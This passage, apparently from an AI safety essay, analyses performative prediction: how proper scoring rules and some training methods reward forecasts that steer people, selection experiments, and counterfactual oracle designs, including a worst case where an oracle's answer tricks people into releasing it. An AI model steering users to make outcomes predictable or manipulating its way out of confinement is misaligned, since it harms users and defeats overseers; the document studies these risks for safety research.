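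The first term is the new model's loss on today's data, which ordinary learning reduces. The bracket is the change in loss from changing people. Suppose the app now announces 0.5, so that half its users endorse the advice. On today's data, a forecast of 1 has an error of 0.5, twice that of the current forecast. The performative risk of forecasting 1 is 0.2, so steering contributes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A predictor that compared forecasts only on past data would reject the forecast of 1, but this example doesn't show whether real training limits predictors to that comparison.

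### When people respond strongly

The convergence condition rules out strong influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still settle down if some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. The example is a video site that predicts how long a visitor will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Watch time is then s + βp, where s is the part due to the quality of the video, p is the prediction, and β is the strength of the feedback. If the site adds a penalty of strength δ for large predictions each time it retrains, the next prediction is

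(s + βp)/(1 + δ)

The predictions converge whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes them converge however strong the feedback is. They settle at s/(1 + δ − β), which is proportional to the quality of the video.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is 10 minutes and β is 1.5. Without a penalty, predictions that start at 10 minutes grow without limit. The only accurate prediction would be −20 minutes, which is impossible because watch time can't be negative. With a penalty of δ = 1, the predictions settle at 20 minutes, but people then watch for 40. Whenever predictions settle in this way, they are too low, and people watch for 1 + δ times as long as predicted.

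The developer can undo the distortion, because two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate β and s, as Hardt also shows. A similar calculation for later verdicts would separate what people think of some advice from what the forecasts led them to think. But β and s must stay the same from one round to the next, so if people's standards are drifting, the developer can't calculate either number from two rounds.

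The strength of the feedback may also vary from item to item. Two videos of equal quality could both have s at 10 minutes but feedback strengths of 0.5 and 1.5. With δ = 1, their predictions would settle at about 6.7 and 20 minutes respectively. A site that ranked videos by these predictions would favour the one whose audience is easier to influence.

### Why honesty stops paying

The squared error in these examples comes from the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every p, and strictly proper if every dishonest forecast scores strictly less. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the true probability is itself a function f(p) of the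 forecast, so that a forecaster maximises S(p, f(p)).

Let G(q) be the expected score for an honest forecast of q. For every proper rule, G is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards. Under the usual rules, G is lowest at one half and highest at 0 and 1, since near-certain events are easier to predict. This is normally harmless because the forecaster can't choose which events to predict, but a forecaster with influence can raise its expected score by making people more predictable.

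For two outcomes and a smooth rule, the expected score is

S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p)

and its slope in p is

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p)

At a fixed point, f(p) − p is zero, so only G′(p)f′(p) remains. Unless this product is also zero, the forecaster can raise the score by moving away from the accurate forecast. The product is zero if the forecast has no influence at that point, or if G is flat there, which for squared error is at one half. G is flat at the fixed point in the invented app, but the accurate forecast there is at the bottom of the curve instead of the top.

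Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a smooth reaction function drawn at random under mild conditions, the probability is zero that a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also accurate. They also show that no strictly proper scoring rule always gives an accurate forecast the best score. For each rule and each fixed point between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function with a slope below 1 and no other fixed point, under which some inaccurate forecast scores higher than the accurate one.

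Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are an important exception. If people believed every forecast the app gave them, a forecast of 1 would make endorsement certain. It would then earn a perfect score for accuracy, even though it alone had caused the endorsement.

The same slope shows how inaccurate a best-scoring forecast can be. If the forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there must be zero, which gives

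p − f(p) = f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p)

For squared error, G′(p)/G″(p) is p − ½, so the inaccuracy is at most half the steepest slope of f. If a ten-point change in the forecast moves the truth by at most one point, the forecast is off by at most five points. The limit also holds for forecasts of 0 and 1.

The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, can reduce the error. It gives the forecaster the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Under this rule, the gap between the announced and true probabilities is at most only about 0.22 times the steepest slope. A forecaster that announces certainty and is wrong receives an infinitely bad score, so in the invented example it would announce about 84% or 16% instead of 1 or 0. The true probability would then be 70% or 30%, respectively. Users would still end up further towards one side than under the accurate forecast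 of 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using random linear reaction functions and the quadratic scoring rule. In 948 completed runs, the average straight-line distance between the five probabilities in the best-scoring forecast and the five true probabilities was 0.10. The simulations suggest that sizeable errors aren't confined to hand-picked cases, but random functions can't show how strongly real people respond to forecasts.

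### A newspaper predicts a bank run

In their best-known example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their own. The reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts are accurate in this case: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The quadratic score in the table below is 1 minus twice the expected squared error, so a perfect forecaster scores 1.

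| Forecast | True probability of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The AI earns the most by forecasting 1. That forecast is off by 5.4 points, and it causes a run that a forecast of 0.1 would probably have prevented. The AI can have this incentive without any intent to harm the bank, because a panic is slightly easier to predict than calm under this reaction function.

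Retraining would avoid the forecast of 1 but could still end badly. The slope of f is below 1 at 0.1 and at 0.9, so forecasts that start near either point move closer to it. At 0.6 the slope is about 1.2, so forecasts that start nearby move away. A newspaper that first announced 55% would settle at 10%, and one that first announced 65% would settle at 90%. Both newspapers would finish with honest, accurate forecasts, but in the second case the bank would very probably face a run.

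The same could happen with later verdicts if people endorse what they expect others to endorse. An assistant that started with a slightly higher forecast of approval would end up with approval, and with a record of having predicted it accurately. Accuracy is a reasonable standard of honesty, but when a forecaster could bring about either of two outcomes, it doesn't show which one is better.

### Changing the scoring rule

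Oesterheld and colleagues found a way to limit the inaccuracy when there are two outcomes. The inaccuracy depends on the ratio G′(p)/G″(p), which a designer can make small everywhere by choosing a rule that grows exponentially. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), then G″(p) is K times G′(p), and the inaccuracy is at most the steepest slope of f divided by K.

For the invented app, the slope is 0.6, so K = 60 limits the error to one percentage point. The best forecast is then 52.5%, and the true probability is 51.5%. This forecast leaves users almost evenly divided, as the accurate forecast would.

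This repair penalizes some errors much more than others. With K = 60, the penalty for a small error is about 22,000 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI trained this way might become careful about probabilities near two thirds but careless about those near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, which grows exponentially as the designer demands more accuracy.

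The repair also leaves the forecaster free to choose among accurate forecasts. The exponential rule gives higher scores to higher probabilities, so with a large enough K the newspaper's AI would choose a forecast close to 0.9. The mirror-image rule would lead it to choose one close to 0.1. The designer therefore has to know in advance which outcome is better, and a developer who asks for people's later verdicts usually doesn't know that.

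No such repair exists for three or more outcomes. For any given strength of influence, every proper scoring rule leaves at least a certain amount of error, and this minimum shrinks only in proportion to the influence. With three outcomes, a forecast can move along a curve on which all honest forecasts earn the same score, whereas with two it can move only up or down. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function in which misreporting along such a curve pushes the true probabilities across it, towards outcomes that score higher.

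Many later verdicts have more than two possible answers, such as the 1-to-5 ratings that participants in the mock shop gave the chatbots. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each possible rating wouldn't help if one forecaster answered them all, because the sum of the scores would itself be a proper scoring rule for the five ratings.

### Accurate forecasts without a smooth reaction

Reaction functions can jump, meaning that a tiny change in a forecast can produce a large change in how people react. For example, school counsellors may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some threshold. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can still find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react.

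The method learns one case at a time. For each new case, the algorithm starts with a candidate forecast and weights its past errors in similar cases, giving more weight to those where the past forecast was close to the candidate. It adjusts the candidate upward if those past forecasts were too low on balance and downward if they were too high, then outputs the number at which the weighted errors cancel out. The final predictor makes each forecast with one of the past forecasting rules, picked at random. Its average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of outcomes it has learned from.

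By Perdomo's formula, about 25,000 outcomes guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the average forecast is within five points of the average outcome. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may be enough in practice. Timing is a bigger obstacle for later verdicts, because the algorithm needs each outcome before it can make the next forecast. This is easy when outcomes arrive daily but impractical when each one takes a year.

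Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be useless. In his example, people come close to believing whatever forecast they read. The true probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is exactly accurate. But a forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average. No test that varies smoothly with the forecast can distinguish the outcomes from ones drawn with the announced probabilities. Yet this forecaster's expected squared error is about 0.25, almost the worst possible here, while announcing 0 or 1 would reduce it to 0.01.

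Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such a world has to steer people as well as describe them, which follows if the goal is small errors. But people in the example have hardly any view of their own, and a forecaster who announces 1 predicts their verdict well only because the announcement produced it. If the forecast is meant to find out what people would endorse, the smaller error has no value. The calibrated forecast isn't much help either, since its 50% also reflects the forecast's effect on the people who read it. In this example, only a forecast that people don't see could leave their own view unchanged.

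### Measuring the influence

A developer who knew the reaction function could check whether a predictor was exploiting it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when past records are enough to estimate this function. The developer needs records of both the predictions people saw and the outcomes, but these aren't always enough. If an app always tells nervous flyers that they have a 90% chance of being glad they tried therapy, nobody can tell from its records whether they were glad because of the therapy or the forecast.

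Random variation solves this problem. If the app had randomly shown 80% to some people and 95% to others like them, comparing their verdicts would reveal the effect of the number. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that researchers can sometimes measure the effect without deliberate randomness, for instance when the app rounds its predictions to a few values. Two people just on either side of a rounding threshold are nearly identical but receive different forecasts.

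Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm can move people. For each person u, let z(u) be some fact about them as things stand, and let z_a(u) be the same fact if the firm took action a. The firm's performative power is

P = the largest value, over all actions a, of the average expected distance between z(u) and z_a(u)

If the invented app currently announces 0.5, and z is a user's chance of endorsing the advice, then the app's performative power is 0.3, because switching the announcement to 0 or 1 would change that chance by 0.3.

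The measure depends on what the firm could do, regardless of what it does or why. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering, so it does about as well by learning from existing data. This makes the measure useful as a safety check. If none of the forecasts a predictor could make would move people much, a developer can know that it has little to gain from manipulation without inspecting its reasoning.

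A single experiment gives a lower limit on a developer's performative power over endorsement. Suppose a developer hides the forecasts from a random half of users, and a year later 50% of them endorse the advice, compared with 62% of those who saw the forecasts. The developer's performative power is then at least 0.12. It could be much larger, since a different forecast might have had a bigger effect. Comparing averages also misses changes that cancel out, as when the forecasts lead some users to endorse the advice and just as many others not to.

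In Hardt and colleagues' economic model, a monopoly has the most power of this kind, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. Competition reduces this power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes can end up with none. The result on tailoring is worrying for personal assistants, which speak to each user separately. Competition may offer less protection when a forecast changes people's opinions. People in the model deliberately change themselves to get a better prediction, and they stop when the effort outweighs the value of the service. Someone whose opinion shifts while reading a forecast may not notice any burden, and so would have no reason to switch to a competitor.

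## Whether training for accuracy teaches a predictor to steer

Even if a scoring rule gives its best score to a forecast that changes people, training may never produce that forecast. Training changes the predictor in many small steps, each based on an estimate of what would have scored better, rather than comparing every possible forecast and keeping the best one. Whether the predictor learns to steer depends on whether those estimates include the forecast's effect on people.

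### What the gradient leaves out

The gradient shows how the score changes when the forecast moves slightly. For a yes-or-no forecast p, it is the slope given earlier, which has an accuracy term and an influence term:

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p)

The accuracy term, on the left, is the gain from moving the forecast closer to the truth while people stay the same. The influence term, on the right, is the gain from changing people.

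In the invented app, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the accuracy term under squared error is 2(f(p) − p) and the influence term is 0.6(2p − 1). If the app announces 0.7, 62% of users endorse the advice, so the accuracy term is −0.16 and the influence term is +0.24. Their sum is positive, so training on both would push the forecast up, eventually to 1. Training on the accuracy term alone would push it down to 0.5, the accurate forecast.

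Ordinary supervised training uses only the accuracy term. The developer records which users endorsed the advice, and the software calculates how a slightly different forecast would have scored on those same answers. It treats the answers as constants, which programmers call a stop-gradient, because it has no formula connecting them to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average training step is then G″(p)(f(p) − p), which is normally zero only at a fixed point. They also prove that small enough steps converge to a nearby fixed point if people don't react too strongly. For a yes-or-no forecast, a slope of f below 1 at the fixed point is enough. A strongly self-defeating forecast meets this condition, so small steps can converge even where full retraining would swing back and forth.

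Language models first learn to predict text in this way, with the next word already fixed. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a policy gradient method tries various forecasts and makes the ones that score well more likely, whatever the reason for their score. In the app, forecasts of 1 score 0.8 on average and forecasts of 0.5 score 0.75, so the method would learn to announce 1, or 0, which scores the same. Q-learning, which estimates the average score of each possible forecast and picks the forecast with the highest, would do so too. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that both methods bring back the incentive to steer.

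This matters in practice because some developers already train forecasters by reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues, for example, trained their Polymarket forecaster with an adapted version of GRPO, a policy gradient method. The outcomes they trained on were already settled, but if a developer used policy gradients on live forecasts that people read before the outcome, the training could reward steering directly.

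### Which fixed point training reaches

Treating outcomes as given doesn't determine which accurate forecast the predictor ends up with. In the bank example, gradient training, like retraining, ends at 10% or 90% depending on whether it starts below or above 60%. The starting point may depend on something as arbitrary as the predictor's initial settings.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster that picked the best-scoring accurate forecast would never choose one that lies between others, such as the bank's accurate forecast of 60%. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, prefer a predictor that chooses arbitrarily among accurate forecasts, because it isn't selecting among futures to serve a goal of its own. Removing the incentive to influence people is an advantage, but the forecast still influences them,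 and customers can lose their savings in a bank run that nobody aimed for.

### Four ways steering could return

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a predictor could come to steer even if nobody trains it on the influence term.

The predictor might search over possible answers before giving one, either because developers built it to or because it learned to. If it can also predict how users will react, it can calculate that announcing 1 has a higher expected score than announcing 0.5. It can then find that answer when someone asks the question, even if training never rewarded it.

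Developers or markets might also select between whole predictors. Suppose a company tests several versions of the app, each on its own users, and keeps the one with the smallest average error. A version that announces 0.5 has an error of 0.25. A version that announces 0.9 is less accurate, since only 74% of its users endorse the advice, but its error is lower, at 0.218. The company would keep the less accurate version, even if it had trained each one with a stop-gradient. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a similar problem when developers choose a training algorithm by its total score in live use.

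A predictor trained only on historical data might start to steer events once people use its forecasts. It had no effect on the events in that data, so training on that data can't teach it how to treat its own influence.

Finally, developers might build powerful predictors without using gradients. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, keeps whichever variants score best. If the variants' forecasts affected the outcomes they were predicting, the algorithm would reward influence along with accuracy.

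### An early experiment on selection

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how selection affects very small learners. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

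In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. Doing this raises the expected error by at least 0.25 in the current round and makes the next round easier. Learners trained only by gradient descent almost never did it, but they often did with population-based training and large populations.

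In another test, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round, but cooperating added a full point to the next one. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to value only the current round, so it should have defected. Population-based training often produced learners that cooperated, especially with large populations and short intervals between replacements.

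The researchers suggest two reasons for the effect. The first is that a learner that cooperates early in an interval can have a better score by the end, when the algorithm compares learners, but the effect also appeared when the algorithm compared them after every round. The second is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation tends to occur alongside high rewards. The same correlation led Q-learning to settle on cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, without any selection between learners. This happened only under starting conditions the researchers had chosen to favour it, so it shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

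Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so each learner's investment benefits whichever one comes next. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was groups of ten learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning run settled on mostly cooperating.

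In a more realistic simulation of a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article, swapping didn't noticeably reduce how much recommenders changed their audience. Each recommender learned to predict clicks. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Across 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, selection made accuracy improve faster, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster. Selected recommenders had changed users more than unselected ones of equal accuracy once accuracy passed 60%, but less below that level, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the opportunity to change users. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable here because the copies of the audience diverged, so what worked in one no longer worked in another.

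The experiment is good evidence that selection can reward influence that gradient descent does not. It provides little evidence about how strong the effect would be in a language model, since the learner in the prisoner's dilemma had one adjustable number and the news recommender had one hidden layer of 100 units. The simulated users also changed no matter what the site showed them, so only the additional change was due to selection.

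Context swapping is also limited for forecasts of later verdicts, because it only removes the reward for making *future* rounds easier. A forecast that changes its own outcome earns its reward in the same round, before the learner moves on, so an app that announced 1 would keep the benefit. Swapping might help with an assistant that influences a user over a year, but the user would have to keep changing assistants.

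Krueger and colleagues want learners to have no incentive to change people's preferences, which is different from having an incentive to preserve them. A learner with an incentive to preserve them might try to stop people from changing their minds, even in response to a good argument.

### Could a predictor work it out for itself?

The question is hardest to settle for a predictor trained only on historical records. Suppose 40% of the app's users would endorse the advice if they saw no forecast, and the developer trains on records from before the app showed forecasts. Three quite different predictors would all learn to answer 0.4 and earn the same score. The differences between them would show only once users began to read the forecasts.

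| What the predictor does about its own effect | Forecast | Users who then endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.4 | 44% |
| Reports a probability that stays true once announced | 0.5 | 50% |
| Chooses the forecast with the best expected score | 0 or 1 | 20% or 80% |

People on AI safety forums have argued since 2019 about which of these to expect. Much of the argument concerns an imaginary machine from Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would by default ignore the effect of its own predictions. Its model of the world might include a box on a desk that makes accurate predictions, but it would treat that box like any other object. Maxwell thought it would need special code to recognise the box as itself. The machine also couldn't use its answer as a premise, because it wouldn't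 have the answer until it had finished computing it.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on Maxwell's post. He argued that training tends to favour simple models, and that a predictor that has to model itself would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make predictions and to represent how it makes them, instead of storing its method twice. The predictor would then in effect recognise itself. Maxwell answered that training data usually contain nothing about the model, so there may be no second copy to eliminate.

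Lukas Finnveden argued in a comment that the answer depends on the training data. If a predictor trains on outcomes that its forecasts affect, training will favour a version that correctly accounts for its own effect, because that version predicts better. If it trains only on data it can't affect and then stops learning, Finnveden agreed that it probably won't look for self-fulfilling answers. This fits the gradient analysis, in which live training leads to accurate forecasts but not to the best-scoring ones.

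In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell later described a way for a predictor to reach a fixed point without recognising itself. The predictor only has to learn that some machine's forecasts always come true and keep its own predictions consistent with that. In the app, it would start at 0.4, calculate that announcing 0.4 leads to 0.44, revise its forecast to 0.44, then to 0.464, and continue towards 0.5. Retraining would take the same steps over several rounds, but the predictor would take them all before giving one answer.

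*Predictors as agents* makes the stronger claim that a powerful predictor would give whichever fixed point scores best. A reply points out that consistency alone doesn't select that one. In an earlier post, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein give an example in which forecasting an event at either 80% or 30% would be accurate once the forecast was made. A predictor that maximised its expected score would choose 80%, because that forecast leaves less uncertainty about the outcome, whereas one that just reported its probabilities would not favour either. They think training is more likely to produce the honest predictor, since both kinds have to calculate the probabilities, and the extra work of maximising a score doesn't improve the score on historical data.

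Hudson and Treutlein's argument is compatible with Hubinger's because it concerns what a predictor does with its probabilities, while Hubinger's concerns whether the predictor recognises itself. If both are right, training will probably produce the predictor in the middle row of the table, which accounts for its own effect and reports a fixed point but doesn't seek the most predictable one.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues are less reassured in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They agree that training on historical data rewards a model neither for accounting for its own influence nor for ignoring it. But the data include examples of people reasoning about how predictions change events, so a language model could learn to do the same. Even a model that optimized only for the accuracy of its current answer would then have an incentive to choose a future that is easy to predict. They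 add that people reject forecasts of obvious disasters, so self-fulfilling forecasts will tend to look good to the people who read them. This offers little protection when people can't judge a distant future well, or when each person gains by acting on a bad forecast, as when shareholders sell because a model predicts a crash.

Their worry depends on the model choosing answers by expected score. Training on historical data neither encourages nor discourages this, so arguments about simplicity can't rule it out. To test for it, a developer could describe a reaction function like the app's, tell the model that users will read its forecast, and check which row of the table its answer matches. A good result would still leave some doubt about cases where the model had to work out its influence for itself.

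Demski's comments on Maxwell's post describe a process that such a test would miss. Suppose someone often asks a predictor what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts. Its forecasts make the person slightly more predictable, it learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts reinforce that pattern. The forecasts gradually become self-fulfilling, even though the predictor isn't searching for self-fulfilling answers. In the same way, someone who regularly asked an assistant what they would approve of in a year could develop increasingly predictable opinions, even if every forecast was honest.

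## Counterfactual oracles

A forecast that nobody reads can't change anyone's opinion, but it doesn't help anyone either. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way around this problem for oracles, which are AI systems that can affect the world only by answering questions. People read most of the answers, but a random few stay hidden, and the oracle earns a reward only for those.

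The design is called a counterfactual oracle because the oracle's best answer describes a world in which nobody sees that answer. It is meant to be safe however intelligent the system is, so the analysis uses a worst case in which at least one possible answer would trick people into releasing the oracle from its confinement, and release would bring the largest possible reward. An oracle that could earn rewards for answers people read would choose that answer.

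### Scoring only the hidden answers

The process starts when someone asks for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer, o, and a random draw then decides whether an erasure event, E, occurs. Usually it doesn't. The oracle then gets a reward of zero, the operators shut it down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. If E does occur, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and works out a reward R with a proper scoring rule. In both cases the oracle receives

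I_E × R

where I_E is 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

An answer that tricks its readers earns nothing, because every answer that people read has a reward of zero. When the oracle can earn something, it has no readers to trick. The true value of F then doesn't depend on the answer:

average of F, given E and o = average of F, given E

In the invented app, 40% of users endorse the advice if they see no forecast. As with random checking, scoring only some forecasts doesn't change which one is best, so the oracle's best forecast under the Brier score is 0.4. The reaction function, 0.2 + 0.6p, doesn't matter because it describes only people who have read the forecast. The draw that decides which forecasts are scored has to be independent of the answer, for the same reason that a judge shouldn't choose which forecasts to check.

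Hidden scoring keeps the forecast's influence out of the score itself, whereas a stop-gradient only keeps it out of the training steps. Even a predictor that searched for the best-scoring answer would therefore find 0.4. A company could also safely choose between whole versions of the app by comparing them on hidden cases, where a version that forecasts 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.49, against 0.24 for one that forecasts 0.4. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw the design as two copies of the world, and only the copy in which nobody reads the answer affects the reward.

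Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where its forecast was hidden, and its error fell to zero on those cases but not on published forecasts. If a company would earn 6 with the forecast hidden, the network would forecast 6, but publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have stayed accurate after publication. The experiment confirms that training on hidden cases teaches the network to predict what happens when nobody sees its forecast. It doesn't test safety, since a network this simple can't plan to manipulate anyone.

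### Hidden cases as training data

The design also works without a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, describes a predictor that reads a history h of past observations and predictions and predicts the next observation, x. Whenever the operators erase a prediction, they add a special message, e, to the history. The predictor always gives the prediction that would be best if e came next, whether or not it does. If no information leaks out, any two predictions p and p′ leave x with the same probability after an erasure:

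P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′)

Armstrong points out that comparing the predictor's forecasts with and without e would show how much a published forecast could influence people. The operators can also measure this directly, because the hidden cases act as a control group.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in ordinary machine learning terms. An erasure means that the developer has picked that case for training. The label, which in the app is the user's verdict, comes from someone who hasn't seen the forecast. The predictor keeps learning from new cases while it is in use.

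The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already described much the same scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The developer picks a small random share of cases to label, but only after the system has answered them. If the system can't predict which cases will be picked, its training cases can't differ noticeably from the cases where people use its answers. So a system that behaves well in training should also behave well in use. Christiano thinks less demanding methods will usually be good enough, but values the scheme as proof that a robust method exists.

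*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed dataset to keep the effects of released answers out of training. But a fixed dataset doesn't reflect changes in people's standards after it was collected. Hidden cases can capture those changes, but when verdicts take a year, the predictor is always learning from forecasts it made at least a year ago.

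### Hiding the answer only in a model

Real erasures deprive some people of an answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids this by only simulating the erasures. The system learns a model of the real world and makes an altered copy in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would be most accurate in the copy, then displays it in the real world.

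This makes learning difficult, because people in the real world never see a blank screen and the training records contain no examples of one. Holtman notes that Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures supply those examples. Holtman's alternative is to learn from cases where people saw the answer to a different question, and that answer told them nothing about the present one. The app, for example, might learn from users who judged their career advice after seeing only a forecast about a recipe. But many questions about a person's life are related, and a forecast about a new job could well affect a later verdict on leaving an orchestra.

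A developer could also describe to a language model a world where no one reads its output, and ask what would happen there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking such questions and having the model assume that someone deletes its output at once. Hubinger and colleagues warn that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might conclude that something strange had happened in that world, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI, and answer accordingly. They think it safer to specify that people had promised to ignore the output if a random number generator produced a certain number, and that the generator produced that number. Even then, the model might suspect that an AI had tampered with the generator.

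Both shortcuts rely on the model being right about a world that nobody has observed. A few real erasures would let the developer check.

### Asking what people would endorse

The developer asks the oracle how likely a user is to endorse the assistant's help in a year if nobody sees the forecast. Suppose 100,000 people ask for career advice, and the developer hides the forecast from a random 1% of them. All 100,000 still get the advice. A year later, the developer asks those 1,000 users whether the help was good, and a program scores each forecast against the reply. If everyone replies, 1,000 replies are enough to estimate average approval to within about three percentage points.

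The developer has to do more than keep the forecast off the user's screen. If the company normally uses the forecasts to decide which advice to show, it has to choose this group's advice some other way. The assistant that talks to these users during the year can't have access to the forecasts either, because it could pass them on through its tone or choice of topics. Nor can anyone who writes or conducts the survey. When a whole community gives the verdict, as with citations, the forecast has to stay hidden from everyone in it.

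The forecast has to stay hidden until the user gives a verdict. If the user sees it in the eleventh month, the case no longer counts as hidden. Seeing that a forecast is missing does no harm, because it was withheld at random and its absence reveals nothing about what it was. But hiding this year's forecast doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. Reading such forecasts for five years may already have shaped the standards by which the user judges.

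Armstrong and O'Rourke require automatic scoring. A survey meets this requirement, even though it involves people, as long as they supply only the verdict and only the program sees the forecast.

### Withholding an action costs more

Hiding the oracle's forecasts from everyone would not have protected the amateur violinist, because the assistant changes the violinist through conversation. A policy trained on those forecasts would still persuade users to leave their orchestras.

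To learn what people think when the assistant hasn't changed them, the developer would have to withhold the assistant's help from a random group for a year, then ask the group to judge a description of what it would have done.

| What the developer hides from a random group | What they go without for a year | What their verdict shows |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast of their approval | A number | Their view of the help when no forecast has swayed them |
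| The assistant's help | The help | The view of people the assistant hasn't changed |

The larger sacrifice also makes the verdict less informed, because these people never lived with the results. They would probably reject the persuasion that led the violinist to stop playing, but they might also reject the therapy that cured someone's fear of flying, because their own fear was never treated.

Some forecasts require people to act when the oracle's answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns something useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions for oracles, Armstrong considers how to choose among a million AI safety projects. The funders commit to picking two teams at random if an erasure occurs, paying both for a year, and then comparing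 them. The oracle predicts which team would most consistently beat its rival. Each erasure therefore costs a year's funding for two teams that nobody chose on merit. A question about career advice might require people to follow randomly chosen advice, which is a much greater burden than going without a forecast.

### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that an oracle's answer "describes the wrong world" if it assumes no one will read it, since people who consult an oracle usually do read its answer. In one of Heitzig's examples, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed. With no forecast, its chance is 40%. But if the oracle announces 40%, the founder and the investors react, and the chance falls to about 31%. The founder wanted to know what would happen next, so 40% is the wrong answer.

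Armstrong argues for the counterfactual answer because it is easy to interpret. It describes what would have happened if nobody had seen the prediction. A self-confirming forecast could take almost any value, and people can't tell which without understanding the world very well. Correcting the counterfactual answer for its readers' reactions soon leads back to self-confirming forecasts, which in the app means 50%.

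Warnings are a clearer case because, as Holtman observes, people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If the oracle forecasts that 70% of users will regret taking a certain job, and many then turn it down, the forecast was useful to those users because it described an outcome they avoided.

Heitzig's objection is strong when someone needs to plan around what will actually happen, but much weaker when a developer wants to find out what people think of some advice. Readers' reactions to the forecast then distort the measurement, so the developer has good reason to ask about a world where no one reads the forecast.

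### Long waits and other oracles

An entry in the contest suggests that if the oracle stays silent, its users should spend a week without its answer and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle has to predict that message. A version for endorsement would ask people to write to their past selves after a year.

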